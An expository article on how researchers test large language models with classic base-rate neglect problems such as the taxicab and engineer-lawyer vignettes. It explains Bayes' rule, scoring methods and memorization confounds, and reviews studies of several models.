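# Testing Large Language Models on Base-Rate Neglect Problems

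## The base-rate problems and how answers are scored

Base-rate neglect is the common error of judging how likely something is in a particular case while giving too little weight, or none, to how common it is in general. For example, when a fairly good test for a very rare disease comes back positive, the patient is usually healthy, because healthy people are so much more numerous, yet many people conclude that the patient is almost certainly ill. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman trace the concern to Meehl and Rosen, who argued in 1955 that clinicians go wrong when they predict rare outcomes such as suicide from fallible data. Experiments followed in the early 1970s, and most used vignettes, which are short written scenarios followed by a question. Since 2022, researchers have given the same vignettes to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots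 such as ChatGPT, to see whether the models make the same error as people, a different one, or none.

### Bayes' rule and the taxicab problem

The base rate, or prior probability, is how common something is in the relevant population before anyone examines the particular case. The posterior probability is the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence has come in. What carries us from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is simplest in odds, where the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite (a probability of 20% is odds of 20/80, or 1 to 4):

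posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

The standard example of a base-rate problem is the taxicab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1972. One night a cab causes an accident and drives away. The city has two cab companies, Green and Blue, and Green owns 85% of the cabs while Blue owns the other 15%. Someone who saw the accident says that the cab was Blue. When the court checks how well this witness can tell the colors apart in similar conditions, he gets each color right 80% of the time and mistakes it for the other 20% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

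The witness says "Blue" either when the cab was Blue and the witness was right, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, or when the cab was Green and the witness was wrong, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. Given the testimony, the probability that the cab was Blue is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%, so it is still more likely to have been Green. Calculating with odds gives the same result, since multiplying the prior odds of 15/85 by the likelihood ratio of 80/20 gives posterior odds of 12/17.

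Most people do not answer 41%. The median answer and the most common answer are both 80%, the reliability of the witness. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) used a version with the colors exchanged and found that 36% of respondents answered 80%, while only about 10% came near 41%. Bar-Hillel explained that 80% is tempting because people assume that a witness who is right 80% of the time is 80% likely to be right in any particular report. But 80% is an average over everything he might say. With these numbers, a report of "Green" would be right about 96% of the time and a report of "Blue" only 41% of the time, because so few cabs are Blue.

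People do use the 15% in some versions of the problem. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. When they kept the witness but made the companies equal in size and said Green cabs had 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, even though the arithmetic was the same. This was presumably because the accident rate suggests that Green drivers are reckless. The 80% answer is therefore tied to a particular wording and may not be the typical human mistake on a rewritten problem.

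### Three other classic problems

The medical-test problem is shorter. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive. According to Tversky and Kahneman, almost half answered 95%, and only 11 gave the appropriate answer of 2%. The question doesn't give the share of sick people whom the test detects, and Mike and Hazzan (2022) note in *Base rate neglect in computer science education* that the usual solution assumes it is 100%. On that assumption the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, and the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 20 to 999, a probability of just under 2%. The assumption has little effect on the answer, since a test that detected only 80% of cases would lower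 it to about 1.6%.

The missing number matters much more in the engineer-lawyer problem, which states the base rate but leaves readers to judge how much better a description fits an engineer than a lawyer. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of participants that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One of them, Jack, is a careful, conservative man of 45 who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

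The average answer was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by how closely a case resembles the typical member of a group. Jack resembles an engineer equally well however many engineers there are. Their strongest example is Dick, whose description (able, motivated, popular with colleagues) they wrote to fit both professions equally, so the answers should have matched the base rates of 30% and 70%. The median answer was instead 50% in both groups, although the same people correctly gave the base rate for a man they knew nothing about.

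The Tom W. problem contains no numbers. It describes a graduate student as intelligent, orderly and uncreative, with a taste for corny puns and little sympathy for other people. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to guess what share of graduate students were in each of nine fields, and the average guesses were 7% for computer science and 20% for humanities and education. A second group ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to their typical student. A third, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked them by how likely he was to be in each. The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the guessed base rates. More than 95% of the third group thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, even though the sketch was based on projective tests, which the same students thought would pick the right field only 23%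 of the time.

The taxicab problem gives every number needed for the answer, and the medical-test problem gives all but one. The engineer-lawyer problem gives only the base rate. In the Tom W. problem, the reader must supply the base rates and also judge the evidence.

### The dispute over the norm

Not everyone agrees that the usual answers are mistakes. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that people in these experiments almost always use base rates to some degree, and that few tasks fit Bayes' rule so clearly that departing from it proves an error. The taxicab problem illustrates the second point. The 15% is the Blue share of the city's cabs, but the calculation needs the Blue share of the cabs that might have had that accident on that night, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves offered 41% only "under some reasonable assumptions". The engineer-lawyer problem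 also depends on an assumption, that the description was drawn at random, which Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, considered crucial to whether a reader sees the problem as one of revising a probability. If somebody had picked Jack because he was interesting, 30% would not be his prior. A published reply to Koehler, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found his critique persuasive but defended the Bayesian standard as useful. That defense seems right for the taxicab problem. Different assumptions can justify an answer somewhat above or below 41%, but 80% is correct only if the two colors were equally likely to begin with, which nothing in the vignette suggests.

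Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, objected instead to the use of percentages. They rewrote such problems in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as people might encounter them. For example, out of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer; 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer. The correct answer is that 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, and finding it doesn't require multiplying by a base rate because the counts already include it. Across 15 problems, students reasoned in a Bayesian way in 16% of their answers with ordinary percentages and in 46% to 50% with frequencies. At least half the answers were still not Bayesian with frequencies, so the format doesn't explain every failure, but a poor score on the percentage version is weak evidence that someone lacks the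 ability to reason this way.

### A language model as a test subject

A large language model learns to predict how a passage continues by training on an enormous amount of text. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained on hundreds of billions of words, on a set of classic vignettes. The researcher enters a vignette as a prompt, the text to which the model responds, and records what the model writes next.

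A model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software normally picks among them partly by chance. Binz and Schulz removed this randomness by setting the parameter that controls it, the "temperature", to zero. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, instead treated the answer as a random variable, asked each question many times and estimated the mean. A single answer at temperature zero doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one, while a mean can be a number that the model never gives. For example, a model that answered 41% half the time and 80% the other half would average about 60%.

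Whether the model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before a final answer, also matters. Once a model has written down 0.12 and 0.17, it only has to combine them to get 41%, instead of producing that figure in a single step. Many current models write these steps unprompted, but a small change in wording could determine whether older ones did. In one of Li and Rui's tests, replacing "indicate" with "compute" in the question could be enough to make a model work through Bayes' rule.

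Another problem is contamination, which occurs when the model's training text contains a test problem, or a close copy with its solution. The taxicab problem has been in print since 1972, and discussions of it tend to give both the correct answer, 41%, and the popular one, 80%. A model could repeat either from memory, which would make it look like a good reasoner if it gave 41% or a biased human if it gave 80%. Binz and Schulz raised this worry about their own vignettes.

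Later work on other psychological tests suggests that contamination is a real concern. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covered 21 models and four widely used questionnaires, and found that models could recall the items accurately, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. *GenPT* (2026) reported strong evidence of contamination for the pictures used in projective tests, though some of its probes simply asked a model whether it had seen the picture before, and a "yes" is weak evidence on its own. Neither study looked at base-rate problems, but the taxicab problem has been in textbooks for half a century and is probably at least as familiar to models as a personality questionnaire.

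### Two ways of scoring

The obvious way to score an answer is to sort it into one of three categories. For the taxicab problem, 41% is correct, 80% is the human-like error (the wrong answer most people give), and anything else is some other error. Binz and Schulz sorted answers roughly this way, and GPT-3's reply to the taxicab problem was close enough to 41% to count as correct.

The two kinds of error are not sharply separated. Someone who only multiplies 0.15 by 0.80 will answer 12%, and someone who subtracts the 20% from the 80% will answer 60%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found both methods in their students' written work, and the first was the most common non-Bayesian method. An answer of 12% is therefore one that people can reach too, although it is counted with the other errors. Li and Rui point out that low accuracy can also reflect arithmetic slips, missing knowledge or randomness,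 rather than base-rate neglect.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted a student's solution as Bayesian only if the number was right to the nearest percentage point and the student's notes showed a Bayesian calculation. A model's chain of thought allows a similar check, though the steps it writes out may not be what determined its answer.

Sorting works only where there is a correct answer to sort by, and for Jack there is none, since people can reasonably disagree about how much his mathematical puzzles count for. Kahneman and Tversky's solution was to change the base rate and watch what happened to the answer. Call the likelihood ratio of Jack's description R. With 70 engineers in the sample, the posterior odds that he is an engineer are 70/30 × R. With 30 engineers they are 30/70 × R. Divide the first by the second and R drops out:

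(70/30) / (30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

However someone judges the description, the odds that it describes an engineer should be 5.44 times higher with 70 engineers than with 30. A person who answers 50% with 30 engineers should answer 84% with 70, and a person who answers 80% should answer 96%. The comparison uses odds because the correct shift in percentage points depends on the starting answer: it is 34 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

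People fall well short of this. Kahneman and Tversky's averages of 50% and 55% correspond to a ratio of about 1.2. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a rerun of the problem using only Jack's description. The averages were 52% and 68%, a ratio of about 1.9. These ratios are approximate because they come from group averages. The base rate noticeably affected the newer respondents' answers, but much less than it should have.

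The method is easy to apply to language models, and Li and Rui used it with groups of 75 and 25, for which the ratio should be 9. People who see several base rates in a row pay more attention to them, so psychologists often give each version to a different group of participants. This isn't necessary with a model, which can receive the two versions in separate prompts.

The ratio test can't catch a model that ignores Jack's description and repeats the stated base rate, because the model will answer 30% and 70%, and the ratio of those odds is exactly 5.44. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that every model gave a lower probability with 30 engineers than with 70, but three of the models often returned the stated base rates. That would be the right answer for Dick, but for Jack it ignores the evidence, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect. To catch this,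 a tester has to check that the answers differ from the base rate as well as moving with it.

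## Published problems given to models as written

The simplest test is to copy a published problem into the prompt and score the reply. Binz and Schulz did this with twelve well-known vignettes in a study released in 2022 and published in PNAS in February 2023. They used Davinci, the largest of the four GPT-3 models OpenAI offered at the time, set the temperature to zero and recorded one answer to each vignette.

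### GPT-3's twelve answers

Binz and Schulz marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and as human-like or not. Correct answers and common human mistakes both counted as human-like. Some problems had only two options, the correct one and the one people usually choose, so any answer would have counted as human-like. They added a third option to these problems, a wrong answer that few people would pick.

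The Linda problem describes a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The reader must choose whether it is most probable that she is a bank teller, that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, or (the added option) that she belongs to the NRA, the American gun-rights organization. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People tend to choose the second anyway, and so did GPT-3.

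GPT-3 got six of the twelve right, and all twelve answers counted as human-like. Its other mistakes were on a problem about sample size, a choice between two medical tests, and three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 answered that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

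The count of twelve human-like answers out of twelve overstates how closely GPT-3 resembled people, because it includes correct answers. GPT-3's answer to the taxicab problem, 0.4, counted as human-like, although few people come near the correct 41%. GPT-3's mistakes were ones that people make, but it also solved two problems that most people get wrong, the taxicab problem and a logic puzzle about cards.

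GPT-3 solved the taxicab problem but failed the Linda problem, and neither reasoning nor memory easily explains why. Applying Bayes' rule to the taxicab problem takes several steps, while the Linda problem requires only the observation that a part can't be larger than the whole, so a model that could reason through the first should have managed the second. Both problems are famous, so a model could have remembered either the correct answer or the common wrong one in each case. GPT-3 wrote out no calculation for the taxicab problem, so its reply doesn't show whether it reasoned or remembered.

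### The black cab

Binz and Schulz then kept the taxicab vignette unchanged but asked instead for the probability that the cab in the accident was black. The city's cabs are all Green or Blue, so the answer should be zero or very close to it. They report that GPT-3 answered 0.2.

That number appears in the prompt as the 20% of cases in which the witness names the wrong color. GPT-3 seems to have reused it because it looked like a probability. The answer also conflicts with GPT-3's earlier one. If the probability that the cab was Blue rather than Green is 0.4, then the probability that it was Green is 0.6, and the probability that it was black must be 0.

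GPT-3's reply about the black cab makes it less likely that it had worked out 0.4 from an understanding of the situation, since a reader who understood it would have noticed that there were no black cabs. But the reply doesn't show where the 0.4 came from. GPT-3 can't have copied the number from the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain it. It may have calculated the answer, remembered it or reached it by chance, and the reply is compatible with all three. A person might also assume that a question about a black cab must have a sensible answer and try to find it. Binz and Schulz counted the reply as a mistake that people would not make, but they had no human answers to compare it with.

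Changing the numbers would have been a better check on the first answer. If 30% of the cabs were Blue, for example, a memorized answer of 41% would be wrong. The black-cab question keeps the same numbers, so it tests whether the model can recognize a question that makes no sense, not whether it can weigh a base rate.

Binz and Schulz also altered the card puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the reader has to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly answered A and 7, but when they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. The order of the cards doesn't affect the logic, so GPT-3's first answer depended on how the puzzle was written. They also told GPT-3 that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible, and it still replied that the ball costs 10 cents.

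The paper includes four altered vignettes of this kind, all written to confuse GPT-3. It does not report how many altered vignettes GPT-3 answered correctly, so the four failures show that the model's correct answers could be fragile, but not how often they were.

### Generated tasks as a remedy

Binz and Schulz objected to vignettes not only because of contamination but also because the altered versions showed that small changes in wording could change GPT-3's answers completely. In the 2022 version of their paper, they concluded that, judging by the vignettes alone, GPT-3 could not pass as a human participant in a psychology experiment.

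Their remedy was to have a program write the problems, so that the exact text could not have been in the training data. They built four tasks in this way:

- **Gambles.** GPT-3 chose between two bets with stated odds and payoffs, in more than 13,000 problems. It did better than chance but not as well as people.
- **Slot machines.** It chose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs it had to discover. Its overall results were better than those of human participants.
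- **Spaceships.** It picked one of two planets to fly to and then an alien to trade with, in a game that shows whether a player plans ahead using a model of how the game works. Its choices suggested that it did.
- **Wine casks.** It read which substances were present in 20 casks and what caused what, and then predicted the contents of new casks. It made the same predictions for two different causal structures, although one of them called for different answers.

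None of these tasks tests base-rate neglect. The gambles state every probability and supply no evidence that could change it. The slot machine and spaceship tasks test learning from rewards. The wine cask task comes closest, because the model has to infer one substance from the presence of another. But it was designed to compare observing a substance with adding it by hand, and it doesn't vary how common the substance is. These tasks therefore couldn't settle whether GPT-3 had solved the taxicab problem or remembered it. A program could have generated taxicab problems just as easily, by drawing the share of Blue cabs and the reliability of the witness at random.

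In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) wrote that large language models had shown "astounding successes" as well as "curious failures". GPT-3's two answers about the cab are a small example of both.

### Asking more than once

Later studies gave published problems to newer models, released between 2022 and 2024. Their developers have since replaced all of them, so the scores below don't measure what current models can do. The studies are still useful for understanding the method, starting with how little a single answer can establish.

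Talboy and Fuller (2023) used the mammography problem in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, with the same counts as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's version, so the answer is again 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%. They tested ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard in March 2023, and tested both again in August along with GPT-4. In the prompt, they also told the models to imagine being a human without reference materials and said that guesses were acceptable, which may have encouraged guessing.

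ChatGPT applied Bayes' rule in March and answered 7.7%. In August it estimated "around 40-50%" without doing any calculation. Bard improved from about 10% in March to 7.83% in August. GPT-4 counted the women in each group and reached 8 out of 103 without a mistake.

The calculations were less accurate than the final answers. In August, Bard wrote down the right formula but added up the positive tests incorrectly and then divided incorrectly. Correct division of its figures would have given about 8.4%. The two errors nearly canceled out. The answer would probably have met Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's standard for a Bayesian solution, but it is weak evidence that the model could do the calculation reliably.

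Bard's answer in March was 10%, with the explanation that 10% of women in this group have breast cancer. The figure in the prompt is 1%. Talboy and Fuller make the same mistake in their discussion, where they describe 10% as the incidence. They also count Bard's reply as base-rate neglect, but the reply gave a misread base rate as the answer, which puts too much weight on the base rate and too little on the test result. Because 10% is close to the correct 7.8%, a lenient scorer who looked only at the number might have passed it.

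ChatGPT's apparent decline between March and August, and Bard's apparent improvement, could easily be due to chance, because Talboy and Fuller recorded only one answer per model on each date. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks, ten times each, at default settings, and showed how much a model's answers to the same question could vary. GPT-3.5 solved a similar medical problem, also stated in counts, in six runs out of ten. A model that succeeds 60% of the time will get exactly one of two attempts right 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if nobody has changed it in between. This is only a rough guide, because the two problems are not identical.

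### Mistakes that people do not make

The medical problem in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's preprint, *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), is called the AIDS task. They list it under confusion about conditional probabilities, but it is effectively a base-rate problem. In the wording printed in the preprint, the probability that someone is infected with HIV is 0.01%, the test detects every infection, and 0.01% of uninfected people test positive. The model has to judge how likely it is that a friend who has tested positive is infected.

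Out of 10,000 people, one is infected and tests positive, and about one of the other 9,999 tests positive by mistake, so the answer is 50%. Someone who ignored the base rate would look at the tiny false positive rate and answer 99.99%. A second version of the task gives the same facts as counts of people and asks how many of those who test positive are infected.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used a stricter definition of "human-like" than Binz and Schulz. They counted a correct answer as human-like only if its reasoning was also sound, and a wrong answer only if it was the mistake psychologists had already documented. The table gives the number of runs out of ten that met each standard.

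| Model | Percentages: correct | Percentages: human-like | Counts: correct | Counts: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Bard | 10 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 2 (each of three sizes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the problem used percentages, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 (a model from Anthropic) together gave 21 wrong answers. They gave exactly as many human-like answers as correct ones, and the simplest explanation is that every correct answer had sound reasoning and none of the 21 mistakes was the one humans typically make. The Llama 2 models, from Meta, clearly did not make that mistake, because none of their answers was human-like. All these models often got the problem wrong, but there is little sign that they did so by neglecting the base rate.

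The same pattern held, less strongly, across all twelve tasks. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often of any model, in 22% of its answers, but another 44% were wrong in some other way. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found arithmetic errors, logical errors and replies whose conclusion didn't match their correct reasoning. By contrast, all twelve of GPT-3's answers were human-like. The difference may come partly from the scoring and partly from the choice of tasks. Ten runs at default settings also give a model more chances to make unusual mistakes than one run at temperature zero.

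Bard answered correctly in all ten runs of the percentage version, but its reasoning was sound in only two. One reason may be that 50% is easy to reach by accident. People say 50% when they have no idea, and the infection rate and false positive rate in the prompt are both 0.01%, which might suggest an even split to a reader who has calculated nothing. A problem whose answer was 37% would have been harder to get right without sound reasoning.

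Stating the HIV problem in counts helped GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 a great deal, as it helps people. GPT-4's rise from five to seven is too small to mean much with ten runs. The models generally did no better on the easier versions of other tasks, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic wording was more familiar from training. If so, the HIV problem is an exception, and the improvement probably comes more from simpler arithmetic than from memory.

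They also looked for signs of contamination by noting when a model named the problem. Six of the seven models named the Monty Hall problem, a famous game-show puzzle, and Bard named the Linda problem. No model named the HIV problem, but this is only weak evidence that it was new to them, since a model can reproduce a solution without identifying its source.

### A hundred answers about Jack

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025), in a draft dated January 2026, covers twelve models and sixteen questions, ten of which concern beliefs about probability and similar matters. The researchers repeated each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. They cite two pairs of researchers, Binz and Schulz, and Shiffrin and Mitchell, as precedents for treating a model as a participant in an experiment. Larger and newer models did better on the ten belief questions. Among Google's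 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

Only one of the ten questions is a base-rate problem, so the total scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles base rates. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, gave mostly rational answers to eight of the ten questions but never answered the base-rate question rationally in 100 runs. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B answered it rationally every time, although Llama gave mostly rational answers to only five of the ten questions.

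The question is the engineer-lawyer problem, with Jack's description almost as Kahneman and Tversky wrote it. In the first version, the sample contains 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the model has to give the probability that Jack is an engineer. The second version is the same but with the numbers reversed. Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, the model gets both versions at once, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate. The base rate is still hard to overlook because it is the only difference between them, and this probably raised the scores.

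The reply format may have had the opposite effect. The model has to fill in a template with the probability first and an explanation of under 50 words second, so it cannot write out a chain of thought in the visible answer before giving a number.

Scoring the answers is harder, since neither version has a single correct answer. Bini and colleagues define a rational answer as one that fits rational beliefs, but they don't state which pairs of probabilities they accepted. Some of the three perfect scores may therefore come from models that only repeated the base rates, which the ratio test can't detect.

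Claude 3 Opus's score of zero is just as hard to interpret. Ten of its 100 answers were human-like, and the other 90 were neither rational nor human-like. If it answered 90% with 70 engineers and 70% with 30, it would have used both the description and the base rate, but the odds would differ by a factor of about 3.9 instead of 5.44. A strict scorer would count that as a failure. The percentages in each category don't show whether anything like this happened, because they don't include the probabilities the model gave.

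Repeating the question 100 times doesn't help with this, because it shows only that a model's answer to one prompt is stable. That is still worth knowing after Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's results. Bini and colleagues also told the models to think like a rational investor, which raised the share of rational answers to the belief questions by only about three percentage points across all twelve models.

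They suggest that larger and newer models do better on questions about beliefs partly because more training data and computing power help the models identify statistical truths. That may be right, but more training data also makes it more likely that a model has seen the question before. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, and the larger collection probably contains more discussions of a problem that psychologists have been writing about since 1973. Better reasoning and better recall would both raise the score on a published problem, so a test that uses the original wording can't distinguish between them.

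## New wordings, altered problems and the question of memorization

The simplest way to keep a model from repeating a remembered answer is to write new problems. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 200 problems and gave them to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They also gave four of the problems to each of 455 people. None is a base-rate problem, but the study shows that human-like errors appeared as models grew and then almost vanished.

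### New puzzles without base rates

Hagendorff and colleagues modeled 150 of their questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that includes the bat-and-ball problem. In one of their questions, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to work out how long it took to fill half the cave. The correct answer is 59 days, because the colony doubled on the last day, but 30 is the tempting answer.

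The other 50 questions are semantic illusions, which contain a false assumption that is easy to overlook. One, about who designed the Sagrada Família, puts the church in the wrong place. The tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí, but a correct answer points out that the church is in Barcelona. The researchers counted "Gaudí" as the tempting error only if the model correctly located the church when asked separately.

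The early and small models gave the tempting answer to fewer than 5% of the reflection puzzles, mostly because they did not understand the question. The share rose to 21% in a mid-sized GPT-3 and to between 70% and 90% in the largest GPT-3 models; in people it was 55%. The share then fell to 15% in ChatGPT and to zero in GPT-4. Text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, solved 5% of the puzzles, ChatGPT 59% and GPT-4 96%, while people solved 38%. On the semantic illusions, the three models scored 18%, 74% and 88%.

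The June 2023 preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), gives 10.5%, 79.5% and 97% for the same three models across all 200 questions. The figures in the journal version combine to about 8%, 63% and 94%. One possible reason for the difference is that research assistants wrote all the preprint's questions, while a program generated 100 of those in the journal version.

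ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually wrote out a chain of thought, which might explain their lead. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. ChatGPT's accuracy on the reflection puzzles did not change significantly, and GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. The written steps therefore account for little of their lead.

Exposure to similar questions may explain more of the models' correct answers. Text-davinci-003's accuracy on the doubling puzzles rose from 12% to 92% when the researchers put seven solved examples before each one. The rule "total time minus one day" solves every puzzle of this type, and a model can learn it from a few examples without understanding exponential growth. The researchers accept that the training text may have included enough such puzzles for some models to solve them "from memory". Their new wording kept the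 exact questions out of the training text, but it did not keep out other questions of the same type.

The result makes it plausible that newer models also make fewer human-like errors on base-rate problems. But no question required a model to weigh how common something is against evidence about a particular case, so a model could solve 96% of the puzzles and still answer 80% to the taxicab problem.

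### The cat and the card

In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) wrote a new base-rate problem with the same structure as the taxicab problem. A girl has left a card in one of three books, and only book 3 is next to the cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. When it is, the cat lies 20% of the time, and when it isn't, the cat lies 10% of the time. The cat says, "It is not next to me." Which book most probably holds the card?

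In 100 such cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat falsely denies this in 18 of them. The card is somewhere else in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. The cat therefore denies being next to the card 27 times, and the card is next to it in 18 of those, so the probability that the card is in book 3 is 18/27, or about 67%. In odds, the cat's denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, which reduces the prior odds from 9 to 1 to 2 to 1. Someone who neglected the base rate would trust the cat because it is usually honest and choose one of the other books.

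Araya tested three models in February 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini made that mistake after more than 2,000 words of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 applied Bayes' rule and chose book 3. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 answered twice, choosing book 3 because of the 90% in one reply and accepting the cat's claim in the other. Neither reply combined the two pieces of information.

Araya then asked for natural frequencies and, in further prompts, for a count of 100 plastic blocks. All nine replies to these prompts chose book 3, but four used faulty reasoning. Gemini never counted the 9 truthful denials, and R1 once calculated 50% instead of 67%.

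This is weak evidence about how often the models neglect base rates, because Araya recorded only one or two replies to each prompt. The prompt asked whether book 3 was the correct answer, so a model could be right by saying yes or by repeating the base rate. It also gave the positions of ten objects as coordinates, so a model could fail by misjudging which book was beside the cat. Asking for the probability would have been a better test.

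### Three accounts of a correct answer

The taxicab problem is famous enough that a model answering 41% may be recalling a known solution. Recall would explain how GPT-3 could get the problem right without writing any calculation and then put the probability of a black cab at 0.2.

The model may instead have learned a procedure that familiar wording triggers. Textbooks contain many exercises about witnesses and medical tests, with different numbers each time, and a model trained on them could learn to put the numbers into Bayes' rule whenever a problem is worded like those exercises. Li and Rui similarly suggest that models memorize solution steps. This account explains how a model can solve an exercise it has never seen and then fail one that merely looks different.

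Or the model may be reasoning about probability in general, by working out what could have happened and how likely the evidence would be in each case. The best argument for this is what models can do in other areas. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, mentions formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. A model couldn't have copied new results from a textbook, so it would be odd if it couldn't do the five lines of arithmetic in the cab problem.

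The three accounts predict different answers when the problem changes:

| Change to the taxicab problem | Recalled solution | Learned procedure | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names (trams instead of cabs) | 41%, if the problem is still recognizable | 41%, if the wording still suggests this kind of exercise | 41% |
| New number (30% of cabs are Blue) | 41% | 63% | 63% |
| New structure (the witness says "Blue" 80% of the time, whatever the color) | 41% | 41% | 15% |

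In the last row, the witness is as likely to say "Blue" about a Green cab as about a Blue one, so the testimony is uninformative and the answer is the base rate.

Changing only a number in the problem can show whether a model is recalling the answer, but not whether it is applying a learned procedure or reasoning. Changing the structure as well would separate all three. For example, if 30% of the cabs are Blue and the witness's report is uninformative, recall gives 41%, the usual procedure gives 63% and reasoning gives 30%. A model that always ignored witnesses would also answer 30%, so the tester would need to check that it didn't ignore the witness in the original problem. A model may also combine these methods, for example by reasoning only when it doesn't recognize the problem.

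### Changing the names

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested how names affect nine models. They used problems like the Linda problem rather than base-rate problems, so their results apply to base-rate problems only by analogy. In one experiment, the prompt contained a solved example, either the original Linda problem or a version about a man named Bob, followed by a new question of the same type.

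The researchers asked each model 500 questions twice, once with Linda in the example and once with Bob. They then compared how many questions the model got right only with Linda and how many it got right only with Bob. The two counts should have been about equal if the name made no difference, but all the models did worse with Bob. This would be expected if the models use a learned procedure that the name "Linda" helps to trigger, but not if they use general reasoning, because the example illustrates the same principle with either name. Since the name changed only in the example, the experiment doesn't show that models fail the Linda problem itself when she has another name.

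Familiar names can also make models less accurate. Another question asked whether it was more likely that Taylor Swift's first show on a tour would flop, or that it would flop but she would go on to sell over a million tickets. Models did better on such questions when an unknown "Lauren" replaced the celebrity. Swift's name probably introduced facts about her career that made the longer description seem more likely. That would be closer to representativeness than to remembering a puzzle.

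### Changing the conditions

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided changing only the numbers in problems because they believed models cope well with such changes. If they are right, models are not simply repeating stored answers to familiar exercises, and the harder question is whether they follow a learned procedure or reason.

Yan and colleagues collected 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. Each pair has a familiar problem and a near copy with one condition changed so that it needs a different solution. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the task is to find when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek R1 scored 86% and 23%.

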